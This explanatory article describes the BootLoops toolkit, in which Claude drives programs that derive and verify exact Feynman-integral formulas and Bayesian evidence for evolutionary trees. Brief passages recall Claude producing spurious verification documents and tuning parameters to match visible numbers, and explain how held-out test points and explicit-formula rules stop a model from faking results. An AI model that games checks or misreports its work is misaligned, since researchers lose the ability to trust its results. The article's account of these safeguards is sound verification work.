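The model plans the calculation and runs the programs, which compute every number and symbol. A person sets the target and the standard the answer must meet. According to Schwartz, "no result rests on the model's judgment".

A small example, much easier than anything in his paper, shows how far that can be true. Suppose the job is to find an exact formula for

$$I = \int_0^1 \frac{\ln(1+x)}{x}\,dx = 0.8224670334\ldots$$

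One program computes the decimal to as many digits as the job needs. The model suggests what the formula might contain, say $\pi^2$ and $(\ln 2)^2$. Another program then looks for whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, not all zero, that satisfy

$$aI + b\pi^2 + c(\ln 2)^2 = 0.$$

The program finds $a = 12$, $b = -1$ and $c = 0$, so $I = \pi^2/12$. If the model had suggested $\sqrt{2}$ and $e$, the program would have found no small whole numbers that work, and the model would have had to guess again. A bad suggestion wastes time, but it doesn't lead to a wrong formula as long as the decimal has enough digits to rule out a coincidence.

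For integrals, then, the model's judgement affects whether it finds an answer much more than whether that answer is right. Schwartz's sentence is too strong for the toolkit as a whole, because Claude wrote most of the programs, and a bug in one can produce a wrong result however carefully the model uses it. With an integral, a separate computation would expose the bug. A search that finds no solutions is harder to test, because the program might have found none only because it skipped half the cases, so Schwartz hides known solutions among the cases to see whether the program finds them.

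The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, stay the same from job to job, so only the programs and their documentation can improve. A badly documented program is nearly useless because the next agent won't know what it is for.

### One job from start to finish

To calculate a Feynman integral that nobody has calculated before, the agent starts with the toolkit's instruction files, which explain in plain text what each program does, when to use it, what its output means and how to test the answer. Every program also has its own documentation page. Schwartz includes rules for good practice, such as trying a method on made-up cases with known answers before using real data, and recording the source and precision of every value that later serves as a reference. The second rule would have been useful against Claude's spurious "verification" documents in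 the March project.

The agent then works out what kind of integral it has. The integral's singularities define a geometric shape, which determines the functions the answer can contain. A sphere leads to logarithms and their relatives. An elliptic curve, shaped like the surface of a doughnut, leads to harder functions, and some integrals involve higher-dimensional shapes that are harder still. The program GeoTriage identifies the shape from a differential equation connected with the integral.

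The next programs find the formula. They share file formats, so the output of one can serve as the input of another. SOFIA finds every place where the integral could become singular. Landau Alphabet turns that list into the basic expressions from which the formula can be built, and Ansatzer writes down the most general formula that these expressions allow and counts its unknown coefficients. The integral belongs to a family of thousands or sometimes millions of related integrals, and Kira expresses them all in terms of a much smaller set. This step can use a great deal of memory. Seedling predicts how much beforehand, and also confirms that the family belongs to the diagram. AMFlow.cpp computes values of the integral to hundreds of digits, and other programs use these values to fix the remaining coefficients, much as in the small example above.

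Suppose the agent now has a formula but no program that can evaluate one of the functions in it. If an existing tool comes close, the instructions tell the agent to extend it. Otherwise, the agent writes a new routine and tests it on cases with known answers. It can then compare the formula with a separate computation of the integral, and the two results must agree to at least thirty digits. The new routine goes into the toolkit with a documentation page so that later agents can reuse it.

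### The nine classes of program

Schwartz sorts the main programs into nine classes by what they do.

| Class | What the programs do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction engines | Express a large family of integrals through a much smaller set | Kira |
| Singularities and geometry | Find where an integral can become singular and which functions its formula needs | SOFIA |
| Differential equations and transport | Find the equations an integral obeys and use them to carry a known value from one point to another | Annihilator |
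| Evaluators | Compute integrals and special functions to hundreds of digits | AMFlow.cpp |
| Closure and naming | Find the combination of known constants that equals a long decimal | PSLQ |
| Ball arithmetic | Calculate with numbers that carry a proven bound on their error | Baller |
| Evidence and statistics | Compute how probable the data are under a hypothesis, exactly or within proven bounds | Mixalot |
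| Enumeration and audits | List every case in a finite set, or recompute published numbers | Terrier |
| Integrity | Check the output of the other eight classes | Gatekeeper |

The first five classes exist mainly for Feynman integrals, so the toolkit covers Schwartz's own specialty in much more depth than the other fields where he has applied it. He counts roughly a hundred new programs for Feynman integrals alone. DeepTech深科技 counted just over fifty tools on the project's website, including borrowed ones. The counts probably differ because one named tool can consist of several programs.

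In four classes, including the one for integrity, all the programs are new. Claude wrote the checks and much of the code they check, so a misunderstanding could end up in both, and the checks would then pass. Schwartz reduces this risk for integrals by using independent programs. He keeps pySecDec and FIESTA, two integral calculators by other physicists, unmodified because they share no code with the rest of the toolkit. Another program, Leviathan, works out an integral's singularities a second time by an independent method. Because Leviathan is also new, it protects better against an error in one program than against a mistake in Claude's understanding of the problem.

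### How the toolkit grew

Schwartz had Claude Fable 5 move scattered methods into one framework to see whether the model's skill at cybersecurity would carry over to scientific computing. According to DeepTech深科技, the model also had to write code for methods that existed only in papers.

Much of the porting moved code off Mathematica, a commercial program for doing mathematics by computer. Physicists often publish their methods as Mathematica packages, which contain the physics and rely on Mathematica for general operations such as algebra, numerical integration and high-precision arithmetic. To port a package, Schwartz and Claude wrote their own versions of these operations from published algorithms, then translated the package's code to use them. They did not try to reverse-engineer Mathematica's own routines. SOFIA now runs in Julia this way, and Blade, another reduction program, no longer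 needs Mathematica either.

Schwartz gives two reasons for using open code. Users don't need to buy a Mathematica licence, and the model can read, run and change every layer of the software. The second matters more for an agent. When a calculation fails inside a commercial program, the agent can only try to work around the problem, but with open code it can look for the fault and repair it.

AMFlow.cpp is an example of such a repair. It was already a public C++ version of an earlier Mathematica package, so Schwartz didn't need to port it. But in calculations with a very large number of digits, its equation solver had to separate groups of solutions that were almost identical. Claude was in the middle of a problem when it rebuilt the solver to do this. Schwartz keeps these changed programs as forks, which are full copies of the original projects with his changes added. The original authors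 keep their credit, and he can offer them the improvements.

Other tools implement methods from papers that had no published code. Eichler computes a type of integral that appears in elliptic Feynman integrals. Mixalot uses a 2009 method to judge whether data come from one population or a mixture of several. Such methods are easy to overlook because a scientist who finds the paper still has to implement the method before learning whether it helps.

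For some steps, Schwartz found no program to adapt. Public software could find an integral's singularities, but he knew of none that turned them into a list of possible formulas, so Claude wrote the code for Landau Alphabet and Ansatzer from scratch, using methods that already existed.

The borrowed work also matters more than its share of the programs suggests. DeepTech深科技 counts AMFlow and Blade among the toolkit's core engines, and points out that the methods and original programs behind both came from Ma Yan-Qing's group at Peking University. Claude could assemble the toolkit quickly because other people had spent years developing the methods and had published them, in many cases with their code.

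The reuse of its programs is the best evidence that the toolkit improves from one problem to the next. Claude wrote Annihilator to find the equations that certain Feynman integrals satisfy. Schwartz later used it unchanged on the statistics of evolutionary trees, where the equations have the same structure, and then on the random-walk problem. Eichler first handled a single function, then whole families of elliptic curves, and later shapes of higher dimension. Schwartz writes that most of the tools were later reused in similar ways. He gives examples but doesn't say how many tools were reused or how much time this saved.

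### Comparison with other AI research systems

Schwartz contrasts BootLoops with three earlier systems that he describes as aimed at autonomous science. The description fits FunSearch least well. Its search can run for a long time without help, but a person first has to choose the problem and write the program that scores the model's proposals. FunSearch's check is similar to the one BootLoops uses for integrals, because the score comes from a calculation that the model can't influence by argument.

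The AI Scientist has much more freedom because it chooses its own research idea. It runs real computer experiments, but its designers also used a language model to review the finished papers. That is a weaker check than a calculation because the reviewing model may accept the same bad arguments that the writing model did.

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, handles most of the steps in a biology project. Its agents search the literature, propose a hypothesis, design experiments and analyse the data. It suggested a drug for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease that damages central vision, and laboratory experiments supported the suggestion. Experiments can show that an idea is wrong about the world, which exact calculation cannot. But they are slow and expensive, and a drug that succeeds in the laboratory may still not help patients.

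Schwartz considers Claude Science the closest relative of BootLoops, because both make AI easier for scientists to use and leave the scientist in charge. *Test Driving Claude Science* describes a first-day trial on a literature review and a small data project that the writer had put off for more than a year. Claude Science didn't get everything right at the first attempt, but the writer called it a "step change". Anthropic claims the application can trace every step from the raw data to the finished figure. A trace makes mistakes easier to find, but someone still has to check for them. BootLoops automates part of this checking for the kinds of calculation it covers, by running a second program and comparing the answers.

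Claude Science covers a far wider range of work than BootLoops, but scientists can use both, since BootLoops can run inside Claude Science or Codex. Running inside other tools also limits how much supervision BootLoops can guarantee. Schwartz designed it for a model working under a human, but a user can leave an agent running overnight and read only the final answer. The tests on an integral would still catch a wrong formula, but they wouldn't detect that the agent had spent the night on the wrong question.

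### Use by others

As of early December 2026, two months after the release, there are no known reports of anyone outside Schwartz's circle of collaborators using BootLoops for research, contributing to its code or finding faults in it. Two months is a short time for scientists to adopt a specialised tool, so the lack of known outside use doesn't count for much against it. But the lack of reported faults isn't reassuring, because hardly anyone may have tested it.

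Schwartz hopes the language model will make the tools easy to use even for people who don't fully understand how they work. His own collaborations are limited evidence for this. DeepTech深科技 reports that he jokingly described his role in the forest project as that of a "Claude operator" who translated Claude's formulas for the ecologist James O'Dwyer. A better test would be for an ecologist to use the toolkit without a physicist's help.

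There are no known results with other models either. Schwartz states that any language model can use BootLoops, and Goodtech adds that it works with Cursor, an AI code editor, but Claude did all the runs in the paper. Schwartz's claim is plausible, since the instructions are in plain text and the programs run on their own. GPT had also solved the hardest integral in the March project, so the mathematics isn't obviously beyond Claude's competitors. But a model that is good at mathematics could still choose the wrong program or misread instructions that worked well for Claude.

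The MIT licence lets anyone extend the toolkit without asking Schwartz. But a routine that an agent writes on one scientist's computer stays there until the scientist shares it. The known growth of BootLoops has so far come from projects Schwartz was involved in, and Goodtech reports that he maintains the work through his own GitHub profile. The toolkit would keep improving without him only if other scientists sent back their agents' programs and someone checked them.

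## Particle-physics integrals checked to thirty digits or more

In the BootLoops paper, Schwartz reports exact formulas for thirty Feynman integrals. For fifteen of them, he could find no earlier calculation.

### What a Feynman integral is

Physicists draw each contribution to a collision as a diagram. The external lines stand for the particles that enter and leave, and the internal lines for particles that exist only briefly in between. Wherever lines meet, the momentum going in equals the momentum coming out. In a diagram without closed loops, this rule determines the momentum of every line, so there is nothing to integrate. Each closed loop leaves one momentum free, and the theory requires a sum over all its possible values. A diagram with $L$ loops and $N$ internal lines therefore gives

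$$I=\int \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{d^dk_\ell}{i\pi^{d/2}}\;\frac{1}{D_1D_2\cdots D_N},\qquad D_j=q_j^2-m_j^2,$$

where $k_\ell$ is the free momentum in loop $\ell$, and $q_j$ and $m_j$ are the momentum and mass of internal line $j$. With three dimensions of space and one of time, each loop adds four integrations, so a three-loop diagram needs twelve. Many of these integrals are infinite in exactly four dimensions. Physicists therefore set $d = 4-2\varepsilon$ and expand the answer in powers of the small number $\varepsilon$, which gives a separate function of the masses and external momenta at each order.

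McLeod (2026), in *The Landau Bootstrap*, a seminar talk at the SLAC laboratory in California, gave a rule of thumb for what physicists can calculate: the numbers of loops, external lines and masses should add up to no more than about eight. Calculations beyond one loop are difficult partly because logarithms and their close relatives may not be enough to express the answer. Numerical integration doesn't help much, because it usually gives only a few digits of an integral in so many dimensions.

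Checking a formula is much easier, thanks to auxiliary-mass flow, a method that Xiao Liu and Ma Yan-Qing turned into a program in *AMFlow* (2022). The program gives the internal lines an extra, artificial mass. When this mass is enormous, the integral becomes simple. A differential equation describes how the integral's value changes as the artificial mass shrinks, and the program uses it to find the value when that mass reaches zero. This replaces the integral over many dimensions with an equation in one variable, which a computer can solve to hundreds of digits. Unlike a formula, which covers every energy, the result is a value at one point only, so a physicist who changes the collision energy has to compute it again.

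### The bootstrap

In the 1950s and 1960s, some physicists tried to use general principles alone to work out how particles scatter, without a detailed theory of the particles. Geoffrey Chew called this approach the bootstrap. *The Landau Bootstrap* (Hannesdottir, McLeod and colleagues, 2024), which Schwartz co-wrote, applies the idea to one integral at a time. It lists the functions that could be the answer and uses known properties of the integral to rule out all but one, without doing the integral.

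Schwartz runs this process in five stages: the singularities, the geometry and general formula, the exact constraints, the high-precision values, and the search for exact coefficients.

A small example is the triangle diagram, a single loop of three massless lines with an external momentum $p_1$, $p_2$ or $p_3$ at each corner. Physicists have long known its formula. Apart from an overall factor, the answer depends on two numbers $z$ and $\bar z$, defined by

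$$z\bar z=\frac{p_2^2}{p_1^2},\qquad (1-z)(1-\bar z)=\frac{p_3^2}{p_1^2}.$$

The search for singularities relies on equations that Lev Landau published in 1959. Roughly, an integral can become singular when its internal particles could exist as real particles with their ordinary masses. For example, an integral with two particles of mass $m$ in a loop is singular at energy $2m$, the minimum needed to produce the pair. The triangle integral can be singular only where one of the three squared momenta vanishes or where $z=\bar z$. These conditions give five basic expressions, which physicists call letters: $z$, $\bar z$, $1-z$, $1-\bar z$ and $z-\bar z$.

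To find the geometry, the programs set $D_j=0$ for every internal line at once and examine what is left of the integral. The triangle's geometry is a sphere, so the answer consists of logarithms and dilogarithms, which have the form $\mathrm{Li}_2(z)=z+z^2/4+z^3/9+\cdots$. The same step shows that the formula has an overall factor of $1/(z-\bar z)$. The rest has weight two, meaning that each term comes from two nested integrations, each using one letter. Each term therefore corresponds to a two-letter word, and the five letters make 25 words, each with an unknown coefficient.

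Three constraints reduce the 25 unknowns to one:

- For ordinary values of the momenta, the triangle is singular only where a squared momentum vanishes. The first letter of each word must therefore be $z\bar z$ or $(1-z)(1-\bar z)$, which leaves $2\times5=10$ possibilities.
- The definitions treat $z$ and $\bar z$ alike, so swapping them can't change the integral. The factor $1/(z-\bar z)$ changes sign, so the rest must change sign too. Only $z/\bar z$ and $(1-z)/(1-\bar z)$ can then come second, which leaves four.
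- Differentiating first with respect to $z$ and then $\bar z$ must give the same result as the opposite order. Only one combination of the four passes.

The formula is therefore

$$p_1^2\,T=\frac{c}{z-\bar z}\left[2\,\mathrm{Li}_2(z)-2\,\mathrm{Li}_2(\bar z)+\ln(z\bar z)\,\ln\frac{1-z}{1-\bar z}\right]$$

with one unknown number $c$. When the three squared momenta are equal, the expression multiplying $c$ is 2.3439…, and so is the integral itself when a computer evaluates it numerically. So $c=1$, and nobody had to do the integral exactly.

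Harder integrals have many more candidates. One of Schwartz's two-loop integrals needs seven letters, which form $7^4=2{,}401$ words at weight four. According to Schwartz, exact constraints usually leave between 100 and 1,000 coefficients unknown. For integrals that involve only logarithms and related functions, the constraints often determine the whole answer, as with the triangle.

Even in ordinary calculus, integrals associated with different shapes require different functions. An integral of one over the square root of a quadratic polynomial gives a logarithm or an inverse sine, and the corresponding shape is a sphere. If the polynomial is cubic, the shape is an elliptic curve and the integral requires elliptic functions. K3 surfaces and Calabi–Yau threefolds continue the series in higher dimensions. BootLoops reuses methods that mathematicians and string theorists developed for computing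 with these shapes.

Physicists are still finding new constraints. Hannesdottir and colleagues use rules about which singularities can follow one another. Some of these rules are more than sixty years old, but the researchers think their power is only now becoming clear. *New Tools in the Landau Bootstrap* (Bargieła, Crisanti and colleagues, July 2026) added two new classes of constraint. McLeod worked on both papers. Each new constraint leaves fewer coefficients to determine from numerical values.

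### From decimals to exact coefficients

The remaining coefficients should be whole numbers or fractions, but the computer only has decimals. Barrera, Dersy and colleagues (2025), in *Analytic Regression of Feynman Integrals from High-Precision Numerical Sampling*, show how to get from one to the other with an integral whose value to four digits is $f=2.847$. Suppose the formula can contain only $\pi^2=9.870$ and $\zeta(3)=1.202$, where $\zeta(3)=1+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{27}+\cdots$. Multiply all three numbers by 1,000 and give each a row that also records which number it is:

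$$\begin{pmatrix}2847&1&0&0\\ 9870&0&1&0\\ 1202&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A method called lattice reduction adds and subtracts whole multiples of these rows to make them as short as possible. One of the new rows is $(0,-6,1,6)$. Its first entry shows that the combination comes to zero, and the others show how much of each number went into it:

$$-6f+\pi^2+6\zeta(3)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=\frac{\pi^2}{6}+\zeta(3).$$

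Another of the new rows, $(3,-11,5,-15)$, shows how this can go wrong. Its first entry is nearly zero, which suggests the rival formula $f=(5\pi^2-15\zeta(3))/11$. The rival equals 2.847015… and the correct formula 2.846991…, so both round to 2.847. Lattice reduction favours the correct formula here because its row is shorter, but ruling out the rival takes six digits rather than four.

Longer formulas need many more digits. Barrera and colleagues write that fitting a handful of constants often takes 100 digits or more, and that fitting 1,000 functions might take 10,000. They use more points to reduce the number of digits needed at each one. The coefficients of a function are the same at every energy, so 100 digits at each of 100 points contain about as much information as 10,000 digits at one point and are far easier to compute.

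Schwartz accepts a relation only if its whole numbers are much smaller than the largest the available digits could support, it stays the same when the program works with more digits, and the program also finds a known relation he planted as a control. The rival formula above would fail with more digits. When the search finds nothing, the program can still establish that no relation exists with whole numbers below a stated size.

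### Solving differential equations instead

When the bootstrap doesn't suit an integral, the alternative is to solve the differential equations that govern the master integrals, the small set left after reduction. If the exact value is known at one energy, the equations give the value at other energies.

Schwartz and Claude choose one method for each master integral before computing any values to fit. An elliptic curve has two independent periods, which are integrals along the two ways around the doughnut. Setting every $D_j$ to zero yields only one of them. If the master integral mixes both, no formula with constant coefficients built from that one period can match it at every energy, so they use the differential equations instead.

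Bootstrap ideas may also help with reduction. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues at Peking University published *Analyticity Bootstrap of Feynman Integrals*, which uses the analytic structure of integrals to determine how they reduce to a smaller set.

### The acceptance test and the BootLoops standard

Once Claude has a candidate formula $F$, a program compares it with a separate numerical calculation $I^{\text{num}}$. Schwartz accepts the formula only if

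$$\frac{|F(s_k)-I^{\text{num}}(s_k)|}{|I^{\text{num}}(s_k)|}<10^{-30}$$

at every test point $s_k$, where a point is a choice of masses and external momenta. No stage of the derivation may have used these points. That matters because of the March project, in which Claude adjusted parameters until its plots matched the numbers it could see. Here it can adjust the formula to fit the sample values as much as it likes, but a wrong formula will almost certainly fail at the new points.

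What Schwartz calls the BootLoops standard for Feynman integrals has three requirements. First, the formula must be explicit, in named functions of a stated set of letters, and each constant in it must be either a classical one such as $\pi$ or a convergent integral written out in full. Second, a separate program must be able to evaluate the formula at any point and to any precision using only high-precision arithmetic. Third, the formula must pass this test at two working precisions.

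These requirements leave the model very little room to cheat. Without the first, Claude could fit a long polynomial to the data and present it as an exact answer. Without the second, its "formula" could secretly run auxiliary-mass flow, and the check would then compare that method with itself. The two working precisions help to expose a rounded decimal presented as an exact constant, since its later digits would be wrong.

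The standard for constants is looser than the term "closed form" suggests. Schwartz and Claude look for a classical name for each constant, but some constants from elliptic curves probably have none and stay in the formula as integrals. The formula still shows exactly how the answer varies with energy, but someone has to compute those constants numerically.

### Why passing is not a proof

Schwartz puts the chance that two independent numbers agree to thirty digits by coincidence at about $10^{-30}$. Even if Claude had tried a billion wrong formulas, the chance that any would pass at a single test point would be only $10^{-21}$. But this treats the digits as random, and in mathematics they aren't. A well-known warning is the integral

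$$\int_0^\infty\cos(2x)\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}\cos\frac{x}{n}\,dx,$$

which agrees with $\pi/8$ to 42 digits and is not equal to it. That is a near miss for a single number, whereas a wrong formula for a Feynman integral would have to come equally close at every test point. Such an accident is very unlikely, but only a proof could exclude it.

A more practical worry is an error common to both sides of the comparison. If Claude gave one line of the diagram the wrong mass at the start, the formula and the check would still match, but both would describe the wrong diagram. Seedling's check of the family against its diagram is meant to catch such mistakes.

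The fit and the check can also share software. Auxiliary-mass flow normally supplies the values for both, although the check starts from a separate reduction. BootLoops does this with AMFlow.cpp, whose equation solver Claude rebuilt. Most bugs there would produce decimals that fit no simple formula, so the search would fail. A simple error, such as an extra factor of two, is more dangerous because the fit would absorb it and the check would repeat it. The independent calculators pySecDec and FIESTA could catch a factor of two even with only a few correct digits, but the BootLoops paper doesn't list their values for the thirty integrals. Sceptics could also recompute some values with the new version of the original package, described in *AMFlow 2.0* (2026). This would avoid Claude's changes to the C++ program but not any flaw in the method itself.

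Loss of precision is another possible common error. *AMFlow* describes a shortcut in which the program solves the equations at several small values of $\varepsilon$ and fits the expansion to the results. If those results have too few digits, the fitted terms are wrong. Repeating the comparison at a second precision should normally reveal the error.

A formula can also be right at every test point and wrong elsewhere. Logarithms of negative numbers have several possible values, and a program that uses the wrong one beyond a threshold will give wrong answers there. The test can't detect this unless some test points lie beyond the threshold.

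The best protection against most of these errors comes from fifteen integrals that other physicists had already calculated. Schwartz used their published formulas only for a final comparison, and all fifteen agreed. That comparison would probably have revealed a general fault in the toolkit, such as a wrong overall factor, but it would not have revealed a mistake in setting up one particular new diagram.

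### The thirty integrals

The thirty integrals have between one and four loops. Geometry, constraints and fits determined 24 of them, and the differential equations determined the other six. All thirty meet the BootLoops standard.

| Geometry | Integrals | Example | Fewest digits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 8 | One-loop pentagon | 66 |
| Elliptic curve | 17 | Equal-mass sunrise | 37 |
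| K3 surface | 2 | Three-loop banana | 47 |
| Calabi–Yau threefold | 2 | Four-loop banana | 45 |
| Sphere, with a K3 surface in a smaller diagram | 1 | Crossed light-by-light box | 33 |

The last column includes only independent checks. For two of the banana integrals, Schwartz also quotes 195 and 197 digits, but these measure how precisely he identified the formula's constants. The independent checks of the same two integrals reach 47 and 45 digits, far more than any experiment could measure, and the extra digits serve to identify the right formula.

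The banana diagrams are the easiest way to see how the geometry changes. Each consists of two points joined by several lines. The three-line diagram, called the sunrise, has two loops, and when the masses are equal its formula needs an elliptic curve. It becomes singular at energy $3m$, the minimum needed to produce three particles of mass $m$. Adding a line adds a loop and raises the dimension of the shape, so the three-loop banana needs a K3 surface and the four-loop banana needs a Calabi–Yau threefold. The three-loop formula starts from the constant $7\zeta(3)$, a multiple of the number in the lattice example, and agrees with the check to at least 110 digits. Other physicists had already computed the equal-mass versions of the sunrise and the four-loop banana, so these two cases test the method but add no new results.

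The kite with unequal masses, one of the new integrals, has two loops and contains a sunrise as a smaller part. When the masses are equal, the sunrise belongs to a special family of elliptic curves whose formulas can use modular forms, a well-understood class of functions. Those formulas aren't available for unequal masses, so Schwartz and Claude started from the value at zero energy and used the differential equation to calculate it at other energies. The result agrees with the independent calculation to at least 125 digits.

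In the crossed light-by-light box, a three-loop diagram, four photons interact through a loop of massive particles, with two more photons crossing inside it. One of the smaller diagrams it contains involves a K3 surface, and Schwartz reports a proof that no formula made of logarithms and their relatives, using the diagram's own letters, can equal the integral. The full diagram suggests such a formula because setting every $D_j$ to zero leaves a sphere. An agent that looked only at the full diagram would have searched the wrong set of functions and found nothing. Schwartz also shows that the expected kind of formula doesn't exist for the anisotropic Watson integral, the old random-walk problem.

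The thirty integrals cover fewer than thirty diagrams, because some are variations on the same one, such as five versions of the sunrise with different masses or orders in $\varepsilon$. These aren't duplicates, since changing the masses can make an integral much harder. Schwartz takes the numbering from a companion paper, where it runs to 35, and five of those numbers are missing from his table. The BootLoops paper doesn't explain the gaps, so readers can't tell from the table how often the method fails.

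The integrals are also only part of a collider prediction. The entry closest to a full prediction concerns two quarks that turn into two W bosons, which carry the weak nuclear force. It covers 76 master integrals, 23 of them new, and includes the exact mass of the top quark. But the formula holds only along one line through the possible energies and angles, and physicists would need results for the rest too.

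### Reactions from specialists

As of early December 2026, no specialist in scattering amplitudes, the field that studies these calculations, is known to have commented publicly on the thirty integrals. Schwartz thanks Nima Arkani-Hamed, a leading theorist in the field, and others for advice and collaboration, but that isn't an endorsement. The closest thing to a reaction is von Hippel's blog post *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026), which is about Claude's nine-loop calculation and came out a week before BootLoops.

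Specialists are using AI too. Mizera, who helped write SOFIA, gave a talk at the 2026 LoopFest conference about a new program called SubTropica. His slide lists Claude Code Opus alongside the physicists Mathieu Giroux and Giulio Salvatori. SubTropica separates out the infinite parts of an integral and then integrates, an approach the bootstrap avoids. Comparing SubTropica with the bootstrap on the same new integrals would be a better check than another run of auxiliary-mass flow, because their methods have so little in common.

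Specialists would be most useful in judging whether anyone needs the fifteen integrals described as new and whether they are in fact new, since an earlier calculation can go unnoticed in an appendix or under another name. Schwartz is an expert in the field, but he has published no outside assessment of either question.

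## Comparing statistical hypotheses with exact numbers

Claude came up with the idea that took BootLoops beyond physics. Schwartz already knew that integrals like those of particle physics also appear in cosmology and string theory. According to DeepTech深科技, Claude told him that a large class of these integrals has the same form as the ones statisticians use to compare hypotheses about count data. Biologists need such integrals to study genes, forests and evolutionary trees, and usually estimate the integrals by random sampling.

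### Bayesian evidence

Schwartz explains the statistics with a coin that lands heads eight times in ten tosses. To judge whether it is fair, one can ask how probable the tosses were under each hypothesis. A fair coin produces any particular sequence of ten heads and tails with probability $1/2^{10} = 1/1024$. If the coin has an unknown chance $x$ of landing heads, the probability of the sequence is $x^8(1-x)^2$, which depends on $x$. Treating every $x$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand gives the average

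$$Z=\int_0^1 x^8(1-x)^2\,dx=\frac{8!\,2!}{11!}=\frac{1}{495}.$$

Statisticians call this average the Bayesian evidence, or marginal likelihood. The ratio of two evidences is the Bayes factor, which here is $1024/495\approx 2.1$ in favour of an unknown bias. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, the probability of a biased coin is now about two thirds. By a common convention, a factor below about three is weak evidence.

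The averaging keeps a flexible hypothesis from being favored just because it can fit anything. A coin with $x=0.8$ would make the observed sequence almost seven times as probable as a fair coin does. But an unknown bias could also be 0.1, which fits very badly, and values like that lower the average. With five heads instead of eight, the fair coin is favored by a factor of 2.7. A tutorial from RevBayes (2015), a software project for studying evolutionary trees, notes that each additional parameter adds another average of this kind, which automatically penalizes complex models.

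### The same integral in physics

Now suppose there are many possible outcomes, that outcome $i$ occurs $u_i$ times, and that its probability $P_i(x)$ is a polynomial in the unknown parameters $x$. With equal weight on all parameter values, the evidence is the integral on the left. On the right is a Feynman integral without its constant factors:

$$\int\prod_i P_i(x)^{u_i}\,dx\qquad\qquad \int\prod_j \frac{1}{D_j(k)^{a_j}}\,dk$$

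Physicists call $1/D_j$ the propagator of line $j$. The simplest integral for a diagram has every propagator to the first power, but its family includes integrals with every other combination of whole-number powers $a_j$.

| | Bayesian evidence | Feynman integral |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | Probabilities of the outcomes | $D_j$, from momenta and masses |
| Exponents | How often each outcome occurred | Propagator powers |
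| Variables to integrate over | Unknown parameters | Loop momenta |
| Step to a neighbouring integral | One more observation | One more power of a propagator |

The last row is the useful one. Physicists rarely calculate every integral in a family separately, because linear relations connect neighbours whose powers differ by whole numbers. The coin has such relations too. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, another head multiplies the evidence by $(k+1)/(n+2)$, and another tail multiplies it by $(n-k+1)/(n+2)$. Starting from 1 with no tosses, eight heads and then two tails give

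$$\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdots\tfrac89\right)\cdot\tfrac1{10}\cdot\tfrac2{11}=\tfrac19\cdot\tfrac1{10}\cdot\tfrac2{11}=\tfrac1{495},$$

with no integral in sight. Statisticians have known this rule since Laplace. For evolutionary trees, the relations are more complicated and involve matrices, but the Feynman-integral program Annihilator can find them.

The evidence integrals are easier in one respect. Their exponents are positive whole numbers, so the integrand multiplies out into an ordinary polynomial, and school calculus is enough to integrate it term by term. The integration involves no logarithms or elliptic curves. The methods from physics are mainly useful here for handling an enormous number of terms.

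Schwartz credits algebraic statisticians with part of the connection Claude noticed. They had already written statistical models in this polynomial form and, in 2009, published a method for computing the integrals exactly in small cases. The new step was to apply the physicists' programs to these integrals.

### A family tree of four species

Schwartz's main example is the smallest interesting problem in phylogenetics, the study of how species descend from common ancestors. The data are DNA sequences from a human, a chimpanzee, a gorilla and an orangutan, lined up so that each column shows the four species' bases at one position. If the position of the common ancestor isn't specified, a tree can only group the species into two pairs, which can be done in three ways. One tree, for example, pairs the human with the chimpanzee and the gorilla with the orangutan. Each tree has five branches,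 one leading to each species and one connecting the two pairs, and the branch lengths are the unknown parameters.

The calculation also needs a model of how DNA changes. The Jukes–Cantor model is the simplest. It treats all substitutions of one base for another as equally likely. Along a branch with an average of $t$ substitutions per site, the probabilities that a base ends up the same, or as one particular other base, are

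$$x+\frac{1-x}{4}=\frac{1+3x}{4}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1-x}{4},\qquad\text{where } x=e^{-4t/3}.$$

As the branch gets longer, $x$ falls from near 1, where the base almost certainly stays the same, to near 0, where all four bases are about equally likely.

Four species can show $4^4=256$ different columns, but because the model treats the bases alike, a column's probability depends only on which species have matching bases. The columns therefore fall into 15 classes, and the data enter only as the number of columns in each class. The probability of each class is a polynomial in the five $x$'s, so the evidence for a tree has the same form as the coin integral, but with 15 polynomials instead of two and five unknowns instead of one.

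Schwartz's choice of prior deserves some suspicion. In Bayesian methods, the prior sets how likely each branch length is before anyone looks at the DNA. Schwartz uses an exponential distribution that makes every $x$ equally likely, so the integral needs no extra factor. But under this prior the average branch has 0.75 substitutions per site, and a branch shorter than 0.01 has a probability of only about 1.3%. Human and chimpanzee DNA differs at roughly one site in a hundred, so the prior is a poor fit for apes. All three trees share the prior, which should cancel some of the effect. Biologists can choose a more sensible exponential prior and still get an exact fraction, provided its rates are fractions, because it only adds powers of $x$ to the integral.

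### Rebuilding the fraction from remainders

An even smaller case with two species and one branch, which isn't in Schwartz's paper, shows why the answer is a fraction. Suppose the two sequences match at two sites and differ at one. Given the first sequence, the evidence for the second is

$$Z=\int_0^1\left(\frac{1+3x}{4}\right)^2\frac{1-x}{4}\,dx=\frac1{64}\int_0^1(1+5x+3x^2-9x^3)\,dx=\frac{9}{256}.$$

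Each power $x^m$ integrates to $1/(m+1)$, so a sum of such terms with fractional coefficients has to be a fraction.

With thousands of sites, the numerator and denominator become enormous, and the intermediate numbers can be even larger. To avoid working with such large numbers, Schwartz computes only remainders after division by a prime small enough for a computer to handle in one step. He repeats the calculation with many primes and combines the remainders.

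The small example works the same way. The denominator of $Z$ must divide $64\times12=768$, where 12 is the least common multiple of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is clear before doing the integral. So $768Z$ is a whole number between 0 and 768. Computing it modulo the primes 7, 11 and 13 gives remainders of 6, 5 and 1. Since $7\times11\times13=1001$ is larger than 768, only one number in that range has all three remainders. That number is 27, so $Z=27/768=9/256$.

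For real trees, Schwartz rebuilds the fraction twice, from separate sets of primes, and requires the results to agree. He also compares the fraction with a high-precision numerical calculation of the same integral. The numerical comparison is more informative because a mistake in the polynomials would affect the results from both sets of primes equally.

Exact fractions also show when two trees are tied. Suppose that swapping the labels of two species turns one tree into another but leaves all 15 counts unchanged. The two trees then have the same evidence, and the exact calculation returns the same fraction for both. Ordinary computer arithmetic gives two nearby decimals that may differ in the last digit. More sampling narrows the gap but can never show that it is zero. A biologist could also find such ties from the symmetry in the counts, without calculating the evidence. They should be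 rare with long alignments.

### Thirty years of sampling

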